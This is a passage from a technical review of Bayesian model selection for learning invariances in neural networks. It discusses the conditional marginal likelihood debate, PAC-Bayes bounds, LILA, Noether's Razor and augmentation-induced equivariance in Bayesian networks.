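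The conditional score can also be used to train hyperparameters. In deep kernel learning, a neural network transforms the inputs of a Gaussian process, and all its weights count as hyperparameters. On small regression datasets, conditioning on 90% of the data gave lower test errors than the full marginal likelihood, and the gap closed as the data grew. In transfer from one set of handwritten characters to another, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.3% with one kernel and from 75.1% to 76.0% with a second, but fell from 76.0% to 75.6% with a third. For estimating head angle from a photo, the mean squared error fell from 0.12 to 0.066 with the best kernel, though the reported standard error of 0.08 is larger than the improvement.

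### Is it more than a validation loss?

Andreas Kirsch's 2024 post on ICLR Blogposts, *On Bayesian Model Selection*, examines these experiments. Kirsch agrees that the full marginal likelihood is rarely the right criterion for choosing a model, but doubts that the conditional version is the right replacement. If training stops before the model goes into use, the model should be judged by its performance at the end of the learning curve, which cross-validation measures directly. Both marginal likelihoods add up performance along the curve, which suits a model that keeps learning from each new example.

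Kirsch's most concrete objection is his finding that the code behind the first version of the architecture experiment computed an ordinary validation loss instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. The conditional marginal likelihood is a joint probability. It multiplies the probabilities of all the held-out labels for each sampled weight setting, and then averages the products over the settings. A validation loss first averages each label's probability over the settings, as the code did. Lotfi and colleagues give an example with two labels and two weight settings, where one setting gives the labels probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives 0.9 and 0.1. The joint probability is 0.09, but averaging first gives 0.5 for each label and 0.25 for the pair.

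The original team corrected the code and reported the same qualitative result. They replied that the error affected one panel of one figure and that most of their experiments used exact calculations. They had presented the conditional score as a small change that improves the marginal likelihood, never as a rival to cross-validation. They considered the deep kernel results its most useful application.

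Kirsch then compared the two versions of the figure and found that the validation loss averaged over weight settings, which the first version had computed by mistake, tracked test accuracy better than the corrected conditional score did. The team's claim that the conditional score beats a validation loss holds only for a loss computed from a single weight setting. For the convolutional networks, the conditional score was nearly identical to that single-setting loss. Increasing the number of samples from the Laplace approximation from 20 to 100 did not change these results, so the samples apparently captured little of the difference between a joint probability and separate ones.

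He also ran a linear regression with 64 features, up to 500 training points and three different priors. The full marginal likelihood did not identify the model that predicted best. The conditional marginal likelihood, which conditioned on half of the data, identified it only once there were about 400 training points. He concludes that none of the criteria is reliable when the prior and the model are both wrong.

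These objections weaken the case for ranking finished networks by the conditional score, since a validation set takes no more effort and seems to work at least as well. They do not weaken the criticism of the full marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the conditional score is more efficient than standard cross-validation when there are many hyperparameters to learn by gradient descent. Partitioned networks make a similar idea practical for learning invariances by scoring each chunk of data with the weights trained on earlier chunks.

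### What a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees

A formal reason to trust the marginal likelihood comes from Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*. With the negative log likelihood as the loss,

−log p(y) = n × (average training loss under the posterior) + KL[ posterior ‖ prior ].

The right-hand side is the trade-off between fit and complexity in a common family of PAC-Bayes bounds, so a model with a higher marginal likelihood has a lower limit on its error. For losses that can be arbitrarily large but rarely are, the bound is

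expected loss on new data ≤ s² / (2(1 − c)) − (1/n) log( δ p(y) ),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails, and s and c describe how much the loss varies under the prior.

The bound assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and it applies to predictions from a random draw from the posterior, not to the averaged predictions. Its constants s and c also depend on the prior. In Germain and colleagues' linear regression example, s grows with the prior variance and the number of features. The bound and the marginal likelihood can therefore rank two models with different priors in different orders.

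The most important condition is that the prior must be fixed before seeing the data. Lotfi and colleagues stress this condition because learning hyperparameters violates it. A guarantee that holds for k models at once requires dividing δ by k, which adds log k to the KL term. Gradient descent on a continuous hyperparameter searches infinitely many models, so this argument gives no guarantee for the model that is selected.

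### Simplicity relative to a prior

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures of generalisation computed from trained weights are fragile. One is the path norm, which grows with the size of the weights along every path through a network. For a ResNet-50 trained on small subsets of FashionMNIST, switching the optimiser changed the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 but barely changed the test error. Another such measure, a PAC-Bayes bound on the weights, gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder.

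Zhang and Louis computed a bound from the marginal likelihood of functions instead of weights, using a Gaussian process on two-class versions of three datasets. The bound ranked the datasets correctly and tracked the fall in error with more data. Because it relies on a Gaussian process, it ignores the optimiser and can't reflect a network's ability to learn its own features. It also compares datasets for one architecture, whereas model selection compares models on one dataset, which is where Lotfi and colleagues found the failures. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) starts from the weights instead and links a larger region of equally good weights to a shorter description of the data, which should favour generalisation.

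In a March 2026 workshop talk, *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, Fortuin, a co-author of the LILA paper, argued that simplicity has no universal definition. He compared three ways to measure it. The marginal likelihood requires a prior, data compression requires a code, and PAC-Bayes bounds require a reference distribution. He concluded that no common measure exists for comparing different classes of models, including different neural architectures.

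Marginal likelihoods can be compared across models, because the probabilities that two models assign to the same labels are on the same scale. But each probability depends on the prior chosen for that model, so a difference between architectures partly reflects how well each prior was chosen. The architecture experiments show this pattern. LILA avoids much of this problem by comparing settings of the invariance parameters η within one network, with the same weights throughout. Some of the problem remains, because averaging over more transformed copies of an input changes which functions the weight prior makes probable. LILA compensates by relearning the prior precision of each layer as η changes.

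### The dispute applied to symmetries

Lotfi and colleagues list learning symmetries and finding the true dimension of a set of points among the strengths of the marginal likelihood. In both cases, the aim is to find a constraint that the data obey.

The critique still applies if the symmetry holds only approximately. Suppose the correct outputs for an image and its mirror image differ by 0.1, and each pair of training images gives one measurement of this difference with noise variance 1. The symmetric model fixes the difference at 0, while the free model gives it a standard normal prior. The table shows the squared error of each model's estimate and the average difference in log score, which is positive when it favours the free model. The conditional score covers the last fifth of the pairs.

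| Pairs | Error, symmetric model | Error, free model | Marginal likelihood | Conditional marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.019 | −1.23 | −0.06 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.005 | −1.16 | +0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 | +2.04 | +0.89 |

The free model is more accurate from about 100 pairs, but the marginal likelihood is higher for the symmetric model until about 530. Between those sizes, selecting by marginal likelihood imposes a symmetry that reduces accuracy. The conditional score switches to the free model at about 110 pairs. As with the sine and cosine waves, the remedy is a prior variance that matches the true size of the difference. With that variance, 0.01, the free model has higher accuracy and higher average marginal likelihood at every sample size. A method that can learn soft invariance and its own prior variances is therefore less prone to this error than one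 that chooses between exact symmetry and none.

Overfitting is less of a danger with a handful of invariance parameters. All training images share the six parameters that LILA learns, so these parameters cannot store the label of a particular image. The penalty for searching over them is also small. If each parameter has 100 distinguishable values, there are 10¹² settings, and log k is 27.6. In one of LILA's experiments on fully rotated CIFAR-10, learning the invariance raised the Laplace estimate of the log marginal likelihood by 22,000. Spread over 50,000 images, the gain is 0.44 per image and the penalty is 0.0006. The gain is far larger than the penalty, but this is not a guarantee, because the Laplace estimate is not exact and LILA also learns the prior precisions.

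The protection weakens as the number of invariance parameters grows. Lorraine and colleagues used validation data to train a network with 6,659 weights that generates transformed images. If those weights were trained with the marginal likelihood instead, again counting 100 values for each would give a log k of about 30,700, more than the whole gain from learning rotations. This is a worst case, since many settings of a network's weights do the same thing. Dhahri and colleagues also showed, with one prior precision per weight, that having many hyperparameters is not always harmful.

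However, a generator that receives the image can do much more than a precision, which can only shrink a weight towards zero. It could turn all the training images of a class, such as cats, into the same picture. The classifier would then receive only ten different inputs and fit the labels perfectly. The Jacobians of all images in a class would be parallel, so the complexity penalty would be tiny. The generator's weights, like those of the network that set the Gaussian process's mean, would have memorised the labels without any penalty. Schwöbel and colleagues met a milder form of this failure when they treated every layer but the last as a hyperparameter.

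One protection is to give the generator's weights a prior and a penalty for moving away from it, as for the classifier's weights. Matymov and colleagues do this for their augmentation parameters. The prior must then encode which transformations are plausible, a choice that is made in advance when using the six fixed generator matrices. Another protection is to score the generator on data not used to fit its weights, but this requires a validation set again.

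## What happens when the symmetry is not on the list, varies between inputs, or the network is large?

The six fixed generator matrices keep LILA from memorising the labels, but they also restrict it to transformations that someone has written down, with random numbers drawn in a fixed way.

The scaled CIFAR-10 images, on which LILA sometimes learned invariance to shifts, show this limit. Immer and colleagues scaled width and height by the same factor, but LILA draws a separate random number for each dimension. If both scaling parameters had their true value of 0.69, the width-to-height ratio would be distorted by more than a factor of 1.5 in half of the copies, and by almost 4 in a few. A single generator that scales both dimensions with one random number would have matched the data, but only someone who knew how the images had been changed would think to add it.

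Such a mistake may not show up in the accuracy or the Laplace estimate. On the scaled images, learning invariances raised the half-width ResNet's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.5% and its estimated log marginal likelihood from −59,300 to −41,700. These gains show that the learned invariance was better than none, but not that it matched the transformation in the data.

### Learning the symmetries of a physical system

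In mechanics the list can be much longer, because every continuous symmetry corresponds to a quantity that stays constant over time. van der Ouderaa and colleagues used this link, known as Noether's theorem, in *Noether's Razor*. Their network learns the energy H of a system as a function of its positions q and momenta p. The energy determines the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Any other quantity C can replace H in these equations, and it then generates a transformation instead of motion in time. For a single particle, C = p changes q at a constant rate and leaves p unchanged, so it generates a shift in q. C = ½(q² + p²) generates a rotation in the plane of q and p. Noether's theorem states that C stays constant during the motion if and only if H is invariant to the transformation that C generates. For example, momentum is constant exactly when the energy does not depend on position.

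The method learns several quantities of the form

C(x) = ½ xᵀAx + bᵀx,

where x lists all the positions and momenta. The entries of the symmetric matrix A and the vector b are the invariance parameters η. Each C generates its transformation through a matrix exponential, as in LILA, but here the program learns the matrix itself. For three bodies moving in a plane, x has 12 entries, so each C has 90 parameters. Ten such quantities have 900, compared with LILA's six.

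To make H symmetric, the program averages a neural network over random transformations. There is no uniform distribution over the group of all shifts, so the program draws the size of each transformation from a normal distribution or from a uniform distribution over a bounded range, which makes the symmetry soft. It learns η by maximising a variational lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

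Van der Ouderaa and colleagues tested the method on three bodies that attract each other by gravity. The usual symmetries of this system are two shifts and a rotation. The method found these and four more that are also correct, for instance because the product of two conserved quantities is itself conserved. Seven of the ten learned directions had a clear effect, and those seven each lay almost entirely within the space of correct symmetries. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted motion.

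| Network | Ordinary test data | Test data with the bodies moved |
|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | 0.0016 | 0.0035 |
| Learned symmetry | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| Shifts and rotation built in | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

The learned symmetry did at least as well as the built-in one, and it helped most away from the training data.

The quadratic form is still a restriction because it covers momentum and angular momentum but not, for example, the conserved quantity that keeps a lone planet's elliptical orbit pointing in the same direction. A neural network could represent any conserved quantity C, but van der Ouderaa and colleagues expect it would need extra priors or regularisation to avoid overfitting.

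### Conserved quantities without a fixed form

*Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (Saltzis and Tefas, 2026) removed the restriction on the form without using the marginal likelihood. Its encoder turns a state and its time into a code with as many numbers as the state. The decoder, the encoder's exact inverse, predicts the state at any other time from the code. Training minimises the prediction error over short stretches of a trajectory.

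If the predictions are perfect, all states on the same stretch must have the same code, because the decoder never turns two different codes into the same state. The code then consists of conserved quantities. The encoder is invertible, which rules out the trivial solution of giving every state the same code.

Saltzis and Tefas tested this on a mass on a spring, a pendulum and the Hénon–Heiles system, a standard example of chaotic motion. On the training trajectories, the typical deviation from a constant code was 2% to 12% of the distance the system moved. At energies outside the training range, it grew to 20% to 31% for the pendulum and the Hénon–Heiles system. Over longer predictions, the errors were similar to or lower than those of *Noether's Razor*.

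However, these conserved quantities reveal less about symmetry, because every trajectory has a conserved quantity of this kind, namely its starting state, even if the system has no symmetry beyond obeying the same laws at all times. Saltzis and Tefas found the energy in the code by fitting polynomials of degree 2 to 4 to the energy they already knew. The fit explained at least 94% of the variance, but it required knowing what to look for.

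LieAugmenter, the 2025 method that learns the entries of its generator matrices, is closer to the original aim because it returns transformations that a person can inspect.

### One setting for all images

LILA learns a single η for the whole dataset, but different images can call for different invariances. An 8 is still an 8 at any angle, but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. If LILA averages over rotations of up to r degrees in either direction, with r between 90 and 180, an upright 6 and an upright 9 share a fraction 2 − 180/r of their rotated copies, which is none at 90 degrees, half at 120 and 80% at 150. A limit that suits the 8s therefore makes the 6s and 9s hard to tell apart. Relaxed layers have the same problem, because their prior variances are also the same for every image.

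Allingham, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations*, learn a distribution of transformations that depends on the image. They treat each image as a transformed version of a prototype, such as a 3 in a standard position. Training has two stages:

1. One network predicts the transformation in an image, and undoing it gives the prototype. The loss is low only if an image and a randomly transformed copy of it lead to the same prototype.
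2. A second network takes the prototype and outputs a probability distribution over transformations. Training maximises the probability of the transformations that the first network found.

Ordinary maximum likelihood works in the second stage because the transformations are now data to explain, whereas in LILA they constrain the function. Suppose handwritten 3s lean by up to 40 degrees either way, with all angles in that range equally common. A uniform distribution over this range has a density of 1/80 per degree. A uniform distribution over all angles has a density of 1/360, and a narrower range gives some of the observed angles zero probability. The likelihood is therefore highest at 40 degrees.

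The distribution can also have several peaks. Allingham and colleagues give the example of 8s that appear at −30, 0 and 30 degrees. Since an 8 looks the same upside down, each image fits two angles, for six in total. A single range that covers all six also includes 8s lying on their sides, which never occur in the data. A flexible distribution can put its probability on only the six angles.

They report that the model captured both geometric and colour transformations. They also combined it with a variational autoencoder, a common type of generative model. The combination assigned higher probability to test images than the autoencoder alone, and it still performed well with three quarters of the training data removed.

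But this model learns how images vary, not which variations leave the label unchanged. Allingham and colleagues point out that a 6 and a 9 can share a prototype, since a rotation turns one into the other. The distribution over rotations for that prototype then has two peaks, half a turn apart. If 6s and 9s are equally common, augmenting a 6 with rotations drawn from this distribution would produce a 9 about half the time, still labelled 6. The model would also learn a wide range of rotations for the faces labelled with their angle, where any rotation makes the label wrong. It can therefore learn a separate range for the 8, but finding the right range for the 6 requires information from the labels. The user must also list the possible transformations in advance, although the model can learn that some of them are absent.

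### The largest tests so far

The largest dataset used in experiments on choosing symmetries with a marginal likelihood estimate is TinyImagenet, which has 100,000 images, less than a tenth as many as ImageNet. Learned invariances made a ResNet-50 more accurate on TinyImagenet. The largest network in these experiments had 133.9 million weights. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues learned the equivariance of each of its layers, but trained it on only the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

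Memory is the main obstacle. On TinyImagenet the estimate had to use groups of 60 images, which leaves out the similarities between images in different groups. It therefore covers only 59 in 99,999 pairs of images, or about 0.06%, and this share shrinks if datasets grow and memory does not. No experiment has measured how much leaving out the other pairs weakens the choice of invariances.

### Does a symmetry still help with more data?

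Larger tests matter mainly if symmetries still help when data is plentiful. In Elesedy and Zaidi's formula for linear regression, the gain from a correct symmetry shrinks as a model of fixed size gets more examples, but in practice models usually grow with the data. In the earlier example, invariance to reordering 20 features lowered the error by 0.019 with 1,000 examples. With 2,000 features and 100,000 examples, it lowers the error by 0.020, so the gain persists if the model grows in proportion to the data. This calculation assumes that the larger model does not learn the symmetry by itself, as a network trained with augmentation might.

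*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) describes the choice between built-in symmetry and augmentation as an ongoing debate. It lists *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) among the more systematic comparisons.

Size alone does not seem to make networks more equivariant. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) measured how equivariant the internal representations of pretrained image and speech networks are under changes such as a shift in hue or pitch. Smaller models generally did better on one of its two measures. On the other, larger versions of two image models did worse, and a third type showed no consistent pattern. The paper suggests that larger models have more complex representations, which makes it harder to find a simple relation between changes in the input and changes in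 the output. These results concern representations, so they do not imply that larger models make worse predictions.

Augmentation can change this, as it did in the molecular networks that Shen and colleagues studied, which became almost symmetric early in training.

### When augmentation makes a Bayesian network equivariant

Dong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, augmentation makes a Bayesian neural network trained with a variational bound exactly equivariant. Earlier work had shown the same for the average of infinitely many ordinary networks trained with augmentation, but approximating that average takes many training runs. A Bayesian network needs only one run because it learns a distribution over weights and averages predictions over weights drawn from it.

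In a network with output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, swapping the two inputs has the same effect as swapping the weights. If both weights start with the same mean and variance, and the augmented data contain every example in both orders, the gradients for the two weights are equal, so their means and variances stay equal throughout training. A single draw of the weights, such as (0.7, 0.4), breaks the symmetry, but the average output over all draws stays the same when the inputs are swapped.

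The general theorem needs several conditions:

- Transforming the input must be equivalent to transforming the weights, as it is for common layer designs.
- The transformed version of any distribution in the variational family must also belong to the family. Distributions that treat all weights as independent qualify for quarter turns, which only reorder the pixels and hence the weights. They fail for a rotation by 30 degrees, which mixes weights and so introduces correlations.
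- The prior must have the symmetry. A Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance for every weight does.
- Training must start from a symmetric distribution and use plain gradient descent.

The proof covers finite groups, though Dong and colleagues see no basic obstacle to extending it to continuous ones. If the prior lacks the symmetry, the prior's influence fades as the data grow. They tested this on FashionMNIST images with quarter turns, comparing a symmetric prior with one whose means were random. With 500 images, the average squared violation of equivariance was 0.057 for the symmetric prior and 0.088 for the random one. With 50,000 images, the violations were 0.033 and 0.035.

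They also tried to make the network closer to exactly symmetric by changing its initial weight distribution. The table shows results for 5,000 training images, each included at all four angles. The last column is the share of predictions that match the most common prediction among the four rotated copies of an image.

| Starting distribution | Test accuracy | Agreement across turns |
|---|---|---|
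| Random, augmentation only | 79.0% | 92.7% |
| Each filter averaged over its four turns | 78.6% | 95.0% |
| Averaged across filters as well | 78.4% | 93.1% |
| Small set of filters copied at four angles | 80.4% | 96.3% |

No method reached full agreement, partly because each prediction averages a limited number of draws. The best method starts with a quarter of the filters and fills the rest of the network with their rotated copies. This is the weight pattern of a group convolution, so the most successful augmentation method began with a built-in symmetry. The optimiser also mattered. With AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, making the distribution symmetric earlier in training led to less equivariance.

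The theorem does not help to choose a symmetry. Augmenting with quarter turns makes the training objective symmetric even if the labels are not, so under the same conditions, augmenting with the wrong group would make the network equivariant to the wrong transformations. The objective also counts each rotated copy as a separate data point, so 5,000 images are treated as 20,000. Its values for groups of different sizes therefore refer to different amounts of data and can't be compared as marginal likelihoods.

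Outside these conditions, augmentation with the right transformation may not be enough. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) created images in which each object is scaled separately while the background stays fixed, and tested whether segmentations scaled to match. Training on such images helped, but the networks remained far from equivariant, even when the equivariance error was added to the training loss. LILA's six parameters could not express this symmetry, because they transform the whole image at once.
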